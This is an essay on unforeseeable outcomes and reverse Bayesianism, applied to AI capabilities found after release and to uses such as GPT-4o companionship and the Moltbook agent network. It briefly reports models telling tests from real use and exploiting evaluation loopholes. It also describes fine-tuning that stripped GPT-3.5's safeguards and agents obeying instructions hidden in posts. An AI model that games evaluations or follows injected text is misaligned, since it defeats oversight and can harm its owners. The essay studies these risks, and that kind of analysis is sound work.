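Urn models and patent counts need long records, but people often have to make a decision without one. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, describes a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, a cactus that has invaded Australia. She can release a moth that may eat it or go on uprooting it by hand. She considers the possibilities that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't, but doesn't think of a third, that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself. The example is based on a real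 episode in the 1920s, when the moth did destroy the cactus. Other introduced species have caused serious trouble.

The conservationist could add a catch-all outcome, "something else", as Kaplan and Garrick did with their row for "other". Suppose she gives it a probability of 10 percent. If she then hears about moths becoming pests, she might give 4 percent to that outcome and leave 6 percent for whatever else she hasn't thought of, without changing any of her other probabilities.

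Philosophers disagree about whether such a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson object that when a person speaks of "everything I have not thought of", she seems to mean the complete set of possibilities minus the ones she can describe. She has no access to that complete set, which may not even be a coherent idea. They add that a general theory should also cover people who don't realize they are overlooking anything. For people who do realize it, Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for the possibilities a person thinks she may have left out. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends catch-alls against the charge that they are defective, and argues that becoming aware of something new always means drawing finer distinctions within what one already believed possible.

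The dispute affects whether people need rules beyond ordinary probability theory. If "something else" was already on the list of outcomes, a discovery splits that outcome into smaller ones, which the theory can handle. Otherwise the discovery adds a new outcome to the list, and the theory has no rule for that.

Neither side's argument determines how large the catch-all should be, but a record of earlier releases can help if there is one. Suppose that in 40 earlier releases of insects, four each had a kind of side effect seen in no other release. The Good–Turing estimate would then give the conservationist a 4 in 40, or 10 percent, chance of a new kind of side effect. She would have to assume that her moth is like the earlier insects, and she still would not know whether the side effect would be trivial or disastrous.

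### Reverse Bayesianism

A person who discovers an outcome that was not on the list has to make room for it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for doing so. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules some outcomes out, and the remaining ones grow in proportion until they add up to 1. Karni and Vierø run this process backward. When a new outcome joins the list, the old ones shrink in proportion to make room for it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a compact formula. If π₀ stands for the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ for those after it, then for any two old outcomes E and F,

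π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

One of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who set out to find a sea route to India. He could have listed reaching India, turning back or sinking as outcomes, but not finding an unknown continent. Suppose another captain planning the same voyage gives those three outcomes probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. He then hears of the continent and gives himself a 50 percent chance of ending up there. Their rule halves the old probabilities, to 20, 20 and 10 percent.

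The rule follows from an assumption about choices. Suppose the captain would rather bet on turning back than on sinking, for the same prize. Neither bet pays anything if he lands on the new continent, so Karni and Vierø assume that hearing about the continent will not reverse his preference. If this holds for all such bets, the ratios must stay the same.

But the continent lies across the route to India, so a captain who understands this should make reaching India much less probable relative to turning back. *Unforeseen Evidence* handles such cases in two steps. The captain first adds the new outcome, keeping the old ratios, and then updates in the ordinary way on anything else he has learned from the discovery. If he concludes that he can't reach India at all, his probabilities change as follows.

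| Outcome | Before the discovery | After adding the continent | After ruling out India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches India | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Turns back | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Sinks | 20% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Lands on the continent | Not on the list | 50% | 62.5% |

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also extend the original theory to discoveries that rule out outcomes people had thought possible. These changes make the rule more realistic but less informative, since it now determines the final ratios only for someone who already knows what else the discovery implies. Steele and Stefánsson accept that becoming aware of something can change a person's other beliefs radically and unpredictably.

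The theory also covers more than ontological uncertainty, because it includes surprises about things that already existed. Two of Karni and Vierø's examples are of this kind. Columbus came upon a continent that existed before he sailed, and French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. Another example, the invention of sound recording, brought something new into the world. Their rule applies in the same way to all three, because it concerns what a person has thought of, not whether the thing already existed.

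Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict how probable the new outcome is. They reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply the starting probabilities either. Schipper shows that the urn rules can supply the missing probability. Suppose a Hoppe urn with θ = 1 started with only the black ball and has since produced six reds and three blues. The chances for the next draw are 6/10 for red, 3/10 for blue and 1/10 for a new color. If a new color comes up, say green, the chances become 6/11 for red, 3/11 for blue, 1/11 for green and 1/11 for another new color. Red is still twice as likely as blue, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The urn also determines the probability of green, but only because we assumed that every draw follows the same procedure.

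### When the process changes, and how much harm it does

That assumption is often false for innovations. A customs officer who had opened 50 packs in 1516 could have made a reasonable estimate for the next few weeks, but it would have been too low for the 1520s, when Protestant writers began producing many new kinds of books. The Good–Turing estimate would have risen only after those books started appearing in packs.

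According to Zabell, Kingman's theory implies that if the order of the cases makes no difference and the sequence never ends, a new kind either never appears again or keeps reappearing forever. The theory therefore can't represent a product that sells well for twenty years and then vanishes. The urn with triggering allows one novelty to lead to others, but its parameters ρ and ν never change, so it can't represent an invention such as printing that changes how quickly people produce new things. All these models are therefore safer for short forecasts than for long ones.

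Even a perfect estimate of the rate would not tell anyone how much harm to expect. That depends on two quantities:

expected harm = expected number of new kinds × average harm from each

Hoppe's urn gave about 7 new kinds for draws 10,000 to 20,000, but that number doesn't determine how much damage they do. The total is $70,000 if each does $10,000 of damage, and $1 billion if six do none and the seventh does it all. Schipper mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares human creativity to drawing from an urn. Bostrom worries that one of the balls may be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, and a formula that counts colors would count that ball the same as a harmless one.

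A record of past harm can help somewhat. If 100 new kinds have appeared and none has caused a disaster, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/102 that the next one will. To use the rule, people only need to be able to recognize a disaster, not describe it in advance. But the estimate assumes that new kinds are no more dangerous than the old ones, which people may doubt if the new kinds are more powerful. The customs officer's 6 percent has the same problem, because his record counts a pack of Protestant tracts and a pack of puzzle books equally.

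## Capabilities found after an AI model's release

People sometimes discover what an AI model can do only after its developer has released it. In 2022, for example, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's language models a set of grade-school math word problems. With an ordinary prompt, it solved 10.4 percent of them. When the researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the same model solved 40.7 percent.

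Whether a capability existed at release depends partly on what it means to have one. It seems natural to say that the model could have solved the extra problems all along. But if it had needed a calculator program that nobody had written yet, or several more weeks of training, we might say that it gained the capability later.

### What it means to have a capability

A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it over, because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. Philosophers call this kind of feature a disposition, since it concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that an AI model's capabilities are dispositions too, so a model can have a capability that nobody has ever seen it use. They write the probability of a behavior v as

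p(v | π, θ)

where θ stands for the properties of the model and π for the properties of its situation. To measure a capability, an evaluator keeps the model the same and varies the difficulty of the task. A model might add two-digit numbers correctly 99 percent of the time and ten-digit numbers 60 percent of the time. A single average would depend on how many questions of each kind the evaluator happened to include.

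Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities, which vary with incentives rather than difficulty. If a model could explain how to make a poison but almost always refuses, it has the capability but a low propensity to use it. Developers train models to refuse such requests. Users sometimes find prompts that get around this training, but the model already had the capability before they found them.

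A test score is therefore only evidence of a capability. *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, points out that anyone who uses scores as evidence in this way already relies on a theory of what being capable means. The simplest theory is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions:

M can do T ⇔ there is some B such that M reliably does T in B

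B covers the wording of the prompt, the settings and any tools the model can use. This definition is too generous, because the prompt could contain the answer for the model to copy. Philosophers often analyze human abilities by asking whether people would succeed if they tried. We can ask something similar about a model without deciding whether it has intentions. If a model is working out the price of six apples, its answer should change when the price of one apple changes, but not when we replace the apples with pears at the same price. A model that copies or remembers the answer will fail this check.

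Deciding what B may include is harder. If B includes only the prompts and tools that exist at release, a model can gain capabilities later without changing. If it includes every possible prompt and tool, the model had those capabilities from the start.

### Why a capability may have existed all along

A released model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it further. For any given input and settings, they determine how likely each possible response is. The possible inputs are also finite in number, because each is a sequence of limited length, made up of words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 items, the number of sequences that are 1,000 items long is

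50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

When OpenAI released its model, it could take math problems followed by "Let's think step by step" as input, and its weights already determined how well it would respond. On this view, Kojima and colleagues discovered something that was already true, so their earlier ignorance was truth uncertainty.

Nobody can try 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs, so it's not surprising that people find some capabilities only after release. Elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance, can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Tests can also mislead. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment as a result.

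### Why it may have come into existence later

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose systems depend on context, prompts, connections to tools and interactions with other systems. Some of these may not exist when a model is released. For example, a language model can't book a flight until somebody connects it to a booking site, and nobody could tell from studying its weights whether anyone would.

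Some dispositions seem to depend on a thing's surroundings. A key loses the power to open a front door when the owner changes the lock and regains it if the owner puts the old lock back, even though the key stays the same. A model could gain a capability in the same way when somebody builds the right tool.

But the shape of a key also determines which locks it would open, including locks nobody has made yet. Similarly, a model's weights determine how it would respond to any series of messages from a booking site. The model has this conditional capability at release, even if it can't yet book flights in practice. This distinction fits the account of Voudouris and colleagues, who treat capabilities as features of the model and the availability of tools as part of its situation.

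Both sides can therefore be right, because they describe different things. A developer who asks what the weights could do under some conditions is asking about an existing fact, but a government that asks whether criminals will use the model to break into banks next year also needs to know what tools people will build.

### Do language models create their own possibilities?

Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible suggests a bolder claim, that a language model keeps enlarging the set of things it could do. Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, tries to develop this idea mathematically. He starts from an equation that Kauffman and others have used to describe how combinations of existing things produce new ones:

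M_{t+1} = M_t + Σ αⁱ C(M_t, i)

M_t is the number of things that exist at time t, and C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The sum runs from i = 1 to M_t. α lies between 0 and 1 and limits how many combinations succeed, especially the larger ones. The sum equals (1 + α)^(M_t) − 1, which grows very quickly as M_t increases. If α is 0.1, ten things produce fewer than two new ones at the next step, but fifty produce about 116.

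Marín adds limits from a model's design, its training data, the text it has already processed and its computing resources. However, the elements being combined in his version come from a fixed vocabulary, and he defines the set of all possible sequences in advance. He argues that the model's "semantic space", its range of meanings, still grows as it processes text, but this gives no reason to think that the model can produce a text outside the original set.

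He also argues that language models are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, one long run gives the same averages as many separate runs. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are ergodic because about half the tosses in any long run will be heads. Marín points out that the early words of a text affect everything a language model writes afterward. A story that begins on a ship will probably continue differently from one that begins in a hospital.

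A process can depend on its past and still have possibilities that people can list in advance. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, and each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same color. The share of red balls may settle near 80 percent in one long run and near 30 percent in another, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone can say in advance that every ball will be red or blue.

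Marín tested his theory on three language models of similar size (GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B). In the first experiment, he gave them 270 multiple-choice questions from high school math and looked for sudden changes in performance as the questions became harder. He labeled the first 90 questions easy, the next 90 medium and the last 90 hard, based only on their order in the dataset. GPT-2 XL and OPT-1.3B did best on the medium questions, scoring 20 and 8.9 percent. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so these scores do not show that either model had learned any math. The experiment also couldn't show whether a capability appears as a model grows, because he didn't train the models or compare larger and smaller versions of them.

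Marín's second experiment tested whether three kinds of limits, which he calls constraints, affect performance. But he calculated "performance" as a weighted combination of his measures of those constraints, so the two were almost certain to be closely related. One of these measures, which counts correct answers weighted by the model's confidence, was zero for the medium questions. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which two models did best on those questions.

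In the third experiment, Marín shuffled the answer choices in 30 questions and found that the models' solutions changed in length and number of steps. The models generated text partly at random, so their solutions would have varied even without shuffling. He did not report a comparison that would separate the effect of shuffling from this random variation.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the assumptions behind many claims about emergent capabilities: the capabilities are new and general, they don't depend on memorized data or other shortcuts, simpler models lack them, and they are unexpected given the model's size and training data. Marín's experiments give some evidence that the wording and order of a prompt affect the response, but they don't establish any of these assumptions. This sensitivity to prompts is already present in a model, and people can investigate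 it before release.

### Three ways a capability can appear

After release, people can find a capability by writing a better prompt, building a tool or scaffold, or training the model further. To see whether each involves ontological uncertainty, we can again ask whether the matter already had an answer and whether anyone could have stated it.

| What people did | Did the matter have an answer at release? | Could anyone have stated it? |
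|---|---|---|
| Wrote a better prompt | Yes | Usually |
| Built a tool or scaffold | Yes for how the model would use it, no for whether anyone would build it | Yes, if the tool was of a familiar kind |
| Trained the model further | Yes, if the training data already existed | Usually |

### Better prompts

Kojima's result is a clear case of truth uncertainty. Anyone with access to the model could have typed the same sentence on the day of its release, and the claim "this model can solve these problems" was easy to state and check. Even when people find behavior they don't yet have a word for, it was already a feature of the model, so their ignorance of it was like the Venetians' ignorance of the plague bacterium.

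The exception is a task whose standard of success does not yet exist when the model is released. Suppose a legislature invents a new kind of tax in 2035, and somebody pastes the law into a model released in 2026 and asks for advice. The model's weights already determined in 2026 how it would respond to that text, but nobody could have judged the advice then, because the tax did not exist. If nobody could have described the tax either, the uncertainty was ontological, but it was about the law rather than the model.

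Voudouris and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence of a dangerous capability by testing a model on harmless tasks that resemble a dangerous one, then estimating how it would perform on the dangerous one. Engineers similarly estimate how much force would break a material without actually breaking it. But researchers lack a well-developed theory of which features make a task difficult for AI models, so they may choose harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one in the wrong ways.

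A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* considers it impossible to guarantee that a model will never behave in a certain way under future elicitation techniques. The contributor thinks evaluators could instead estimate a range for the model's capabilities and act if, for example, the upper end of a 95 percent range crosses a danger threshold. This is reasonable when evaluators can name the capability and have relevant records of earlier improvements, but the range will be too narrow if the next technique is much better than the earlier ones.

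### Tools and scaffolds

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on ways to improve a model after its main training. They covered prompts, tools, scaffolds, methods for choosing the best of several answers, and techniques for generating further training data. To compare these improvements, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in the original training to achieve the same result. If C is the computing power the developer used and C′ is the amount that would have matched the improvement, then

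compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a scaffold raises a model's score on a programming test from 40 to 50 percent, and the developer would have needed five times as much computing power in training to reach the same score, the gain is 5. Most of the improvements in the review had gains of more than 5, and some more than 20. The review included no new experiments, and a gain on one test may not carry over to other tasks. Even so, the estimates suggest that testing the bare model at release can greatly understate what people will later get from it.

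Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for a specific task or letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. They also report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. That comparison includes newer models as well as newer techniques, so it doesn't measure the effect of the techniques alone.

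These figures don't show that the improvements were impossible to name beforehand. Before anyone connected a model to a calculator, a tester could have checked whether the model could use one by asking it to write down each calculation it needed, working out the results by hand and typing them in. It was uncertain whether somebody would later build the connection, but the possibility was easy to state. This was truth uncertainty about a future artifact, as with flying machines in 1850.

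Testers can also learn something about how a model would handle tools that nobody has designed yet. They can invent software with unfamiliar commands, give the model a manual and see how well it follows the instructions. Success would be evidence for the broad claim that the model can learn to operate new software from a manual. That might be enough for a developer to decide whether to restrict access to the model, even without knowing which programs will exist.

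Testing a model would not be enough if the decision depended on what a particular future tool was for. In 1890 someone could have tested whether Hertz's waves would pass through a wall, but not whether they would help a radio station sell advertising. A model may likewise gain a practical capability when people connect it to a kind of organization or industry that nobody had thought of at release. The uncertainty at release about what the combined system would do is then ontological, even though the weights already determined the model's part in it.

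### Further training

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular purpose. It changes the weights, so the result is strictly a new artifact:

θ → θ′

If a new version of a model can do something the original never could, the capability did not exist at release. The original may have had only the potential to acquire it, just as unfired clay isn't fragile in the way a finished vase is but can become so in a kiln.

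Fine-tuning can also reveal a capability that a model already had. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Ten examples can't have taught the model everything it then explained to users, so it is far more likely that they changed its tendency to answer. In general, the less training a model needs before it shows a capability, the more likely it is that the capability was already there. At the other extreme, somebody could continue training with so much data and computing power that the original weights hardly mattered.

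Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it. If the developer has published the weights, it can't prevent them from trying. But most of what they might attempt is easy to name. A developer can write "somebody will fine-tune this model to produce malicious software" on a list of hazards before release, and can try the same training itself. If the data already exist, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can find out whether the training works, though the result may vary a little between attempts.

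The case is different when the training data do not exist yet. In 2040, people might fine-tune an old model on the records of a profession nobody had imagined when the model was released. Its developer could have predicted that the model would learn new kinds of paperwork quickly, because it had already learned other kinds quickly. But nobody could have tested it on that profession's work, or asked what harm a mistake would do to the profession's clients.

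## Uses, user communities and interactions that form after release

People can find a new use for an AI model without discovering a new capability. When OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, any tester could have quickly confirmed that it could hold a friendly conversation. But no test of the model could have shown that thousands of users would campaign for its return fifteen months later, because that depended on what those users did after the release.

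Even so, someone might have predicted the campaign. We can apply the same two tests to four cases: the misuse of GPT-3, communities that modify downloadable models, companionship with ChatGPT, and a social network for AI agents.

### Misuse that OpenAI had not prepared for

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3 through an interface to its own computers. The company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018. It was most concerned about influence operations, which are organized attempts to sway public opinion with misleading material. Later, another main concern was that people would use Codex, its programming model, to write malicious software. OpenAI designed its customer rules and monitoring with such risks in mind.

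OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, and that their purposes were much more varied than it had expected. The examples given are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had anticipated others but not how common they would be. It doesn't specify which example belongs in which group.

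In Kaplan and Garrick's notation, failing to anticipate a misuse leaves out a scenario, s, while underestimating how often it will happen gives the scenario too low a probability, p. A wider search for scenarios could correct the first mistake, and better data on how often such misuse occurs could correct the second. Neither mistake involves ontological uncertainty here, because both examples were familiar by 2020. Spammers had advertised dubious pills by email for decades, and in 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after users got it to post racist messages.

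OpenAI also misjudged a danger it had listed, "influence operations". Earlier propagandists had written long misleading texts by hand, so the company limited the length of GPT-3's responses. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be a greater danger. The listed category was correct but too broad to show which precaution would work.

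These examples don't prove that all the misuse was of a familiar kind, because OpenAI was reporting on its own performance, gave no figures for each type, and could describe only what it had detected. Monitoring designed for familiar misuse may miss new kinds. But a misuse that is missing from a company's list wasn't necessarily impossible to foresee, since the company may not have looked very hard. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations still do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

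### Communities that modify downloadable models

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. Within months, hobbyists were training it to imitate a particular artist's style or depict a particular person, and sharing the results online.

A method called LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues had published in 2021, made this cheap. A model's weights are arranged in large tables. Instead of changing every number in a table W, the hobbyist leaves W alone and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

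W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W. People can therefore share a small file with others, who add it to their own copy of the model and can use several such files at once.

Stability AI expected people to modify the model. Its license required anyone who distributed a modified version to pass on a list of forbidden uses. Such modification had many precedents. Players of the 1993 computer game *Doom* made and exchanged new levels, and open-source programmers had long altered and republished each other's work.

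People used modified image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. This was one of the most serious harms, and it too was familiar. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user with that name posted fake pornographic videos of celebrities, so anyone who left this harm off a list in 2022 had neglected something that was already happening.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. By mid-March, a programmer had written software that could run LLaMA on a laptop, and a group at Stanford had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. Meta's plan depended on keeping the weights within a limited group, and a leak was an obvious risk.

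Hobbyists later began to merge models. In the simplest method, they take two fine-tuned versions of the same original and average the weights:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much each version contributes. The person who makes a merged model may not have trained anything, and the people who trained the original models may never hear of it. This makes it hard to say who should be held responsible for the merged model's behavior. The technique was already known when Stable Diffusion came out, because researchers had averaged models' weights before.

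A developer can't test everything that such a community might produce. If people share 1,000 add-on files, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 ways to choose one or more of them, or about 10³⁰¹. But this is only a practical limit, because each combination is easy to describe. In 2022 it was undecided who would run the sharing sites and what they would forbid. Still, a developer deciding whether to publish weights could foresee without those details that strangers would modify the model, some of them to harm people.

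### How an assistant became a companion

The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, for people in relationships with AI, started in December 2024. By August 2025 it had more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,506 of its most popular posts. Some members described engagements and weddings, and wore real rings.

Most of the AI systems in these posts were not designed for romance. About 37 percent of the posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6 percent for Character.AI and 1.6 percent for Replika, both known for companionship. In about 10 percent of the posts, the relationship had grown out of using AI for something else, such as work, while 6.5 percent described people who had deliberately looked for a companion. These figures are approximate, because an AI model classified the posts and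 a second model agreed with it only moderately. Replika users also have their own forum, which may partly explain why ChatGPT was mentioned so much more often.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

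This history mostly fits the five stages of Lane's exaptive bootstrapping.

| Stage | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 1. New artifact | OpenAI releases a general-purpose assistant |
| 2. Effort to spread its use | OpenAI makes it the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days |
| 3. New patterns of interaction | People return to it regularly, and some write standing instructions that give it a stable personality |
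| 4. New function noticed | Some users realize that they value its company as well as its help |
| 5. Artifact for the new function | Users write and share descriptions of a companion's "voice" that they can reuse when its replies change |

Some users ask their AI companion to describe its own style, save the answer, and paste it into the settings whenever the replies start to sound different. Members of one forum treated this as a way to keep the same companion when OpenAI changed the model.

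Companionship fits the fifth stage least well, because companies had already been selling companion apps for years. In Bonifati's terms, it was new to GPT-4o but not to the world. As with the Mainz firm's printed advertisement, the five stages describe how the use developed but don't show that nobody could have predicted it.

The users and OpenAI also had different ideas of what GPT-4o was for. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to the model, 13 percent described relying on it for practical purposes such as work, and 6 percent did both. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a more advanced model, but that didn't make it a replacement for users who saw GPT-4o as a friend. This is semantic uncertainty, since the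 two sides meant different things by "replacing" a model.

### What the protesters wanted

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Of the posts that were clear enough to classify, 48 percent contained at least one demand.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
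|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop interfering with how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
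| Preserve old models or let people run them independently | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a post could make several demands. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and has not yet checked its classification of demands against human judgments. The accounts also belong to a small and unusually committed group of users, with almost ten posts per account, so the table is weak evidence of what ChatGPT users in general wanted.

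Users made some of their demands in response to things OpenAI did after the release. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. ChatGPT did not have this system when GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so users could not have objected to it then.

### Was companionship foreseeable all along?

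A critic could say that all of this was foreseeable. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man has a relationship with an AI assistant. Replika had more than 30 million registered users by August 2024, according to Pataranutaporn and colleagues.

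People had also grieved over changes to their AI companions before GPT-4o came out. Lai recounts that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described the change as their companion's death. After another service, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, much as GPT-4o users later did using saved descriptions.

Even the campaign had precedents. Users had protested against platforms' policies under hashtags such as #DeleteFacebook. In 1985, angry customers persuaded Coca-Cola to bring back the old recipe of its main drink within three months of changing it. Somebody who knew these cases in May 2024 could have predicted that attached users would organize online if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

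OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, reports that early testers used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company named emotional reliance as a risk and said it would study it further, but its discussion of attachment didn't cover what would happen when it withdrew the model. About fourteen months later, an October 2025 update came with a new set of tests for unhealthy emotional reliance, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

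On the critic's view, OpenAI knew about this kind of use but underestimated how common or important it would become. Recent surveys suggest that it is common. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

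Companionship looks rare when measured by its share of messages. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. A small share of messages could still come from a large share of users. If a third of users devoted 6 percent of their messages to companionship, the rest devoted none, and everyone sent the same number of messages, companionship would account for only 2 percent of all messages. A developer that counted messages might therefore conclude that companionship was a minor use even though a third of its users valued it.

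The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that an AI assistant can affect people's social lives even if they don't treat it as a friend. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity. Those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A test for emotional reliance would miss this effect, although people in 2024 already had the concepts to describe it.

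### The kind of use and the particular group

One reply to the critic is that predicting that people will use AI for companionship is much easier than predicting who will organize around that use, what rules they will adopt and what demands they will make. For example, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, because the moderators found that it distracted from members' experiences. It also requires posts to be at least 95 percent human-written, except in designated threads. We couldn't have inferred from ELIZA's history that people with AI partners would want to keep most AI-written text out of their conversations with each other.

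This reply shows that nobody could have discovered the forum's rules in May 2024, however carefully they investigated, because the forum did not yet exist. But whether anyone could have described the rules or the later demands depends on when we ask.

| What happened | Could someone have described it in 1966? | In May 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| People confided in a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| People grieved when a company changed their chatbot | Probably | Yes, it had already happened |
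| Users campaigned online for the return of an older model | Only vaguely | Yes |
| Users objected when ChatGPT switched models during a conversation | Hardly | Yes, if they imagined such a system |

Much of the #keep4o movement was ontologically uncertain for Weizenbaum in 1966, because there were no social media platforms, hashtags or companies offering millions of people a choice of language models. All of these existed by May 2024. It was still undecided whether the forum and the campaign would come about, but people could already describe them, so the uncertainty about them was mostly truth uncertainty.

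OpenAI had evidence that some users would be attached to the model and upset if it suddenly disappeared. Even without a detailed forecast, this was enough to justify giving notice before it removed the model in August 2025, a decision that proved controversial, but the company gave the evidence too little weight.

The best candidate for ontological uncertainty in May 2024 is the standard by which users would judge a replacement for GPT-4o. Engineers could compare two models' scores on math or programming tests, but there was no agreed way to judge whether a new model preserved what people valued in a relationship with the old one. In Wu's study, 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that the alternatives were not equivalent. Users worked out what "equivalent" meant as they compared models and tried to preserve a companion's voice, much as Italian writers worked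 out a standard for their language after Bembo's edition of Petrarch. The standard was not entirely new, because Soulmate's users had already faced a similar question. OpenAI could have foreseen that people would argue about a replacement, but not the exact terms on which users would judge one.

### A social network for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions toward a goal, such as sending email or editing files. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in late January 2026 with the tagline "Humans welcome to observe." Like Reddit, it has topic-based communities, posts, comments and votes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls it the largest public society of agents to date, with more than two million registered.

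*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) gives higher figures from the site's homepage: 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if every post came from a different agent, 1.3 million agents had never started a discussion, so far more agents registered than took an active part.

The idea of such a network had existed for years. In 2015 a Reddit user created a forum where only bots could post, each imitating the style of a different Reddit community. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town and gave one the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed on invitations, and several turned up at the right time. Anyone releasing a language model in 2025 could have predicted that people would connect agents to each other.

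Unlike the agents in the simulated town, many of Moltbook's agents also worked for people elsewhere, as personal assistants or programmers. If an agent followed a harmful instruction in a post, the harm could extend to its owner's files or email. But this danger was also familiar. Security researchers had been warning since 2022 that language models may obey instructions hidden in the text they read.

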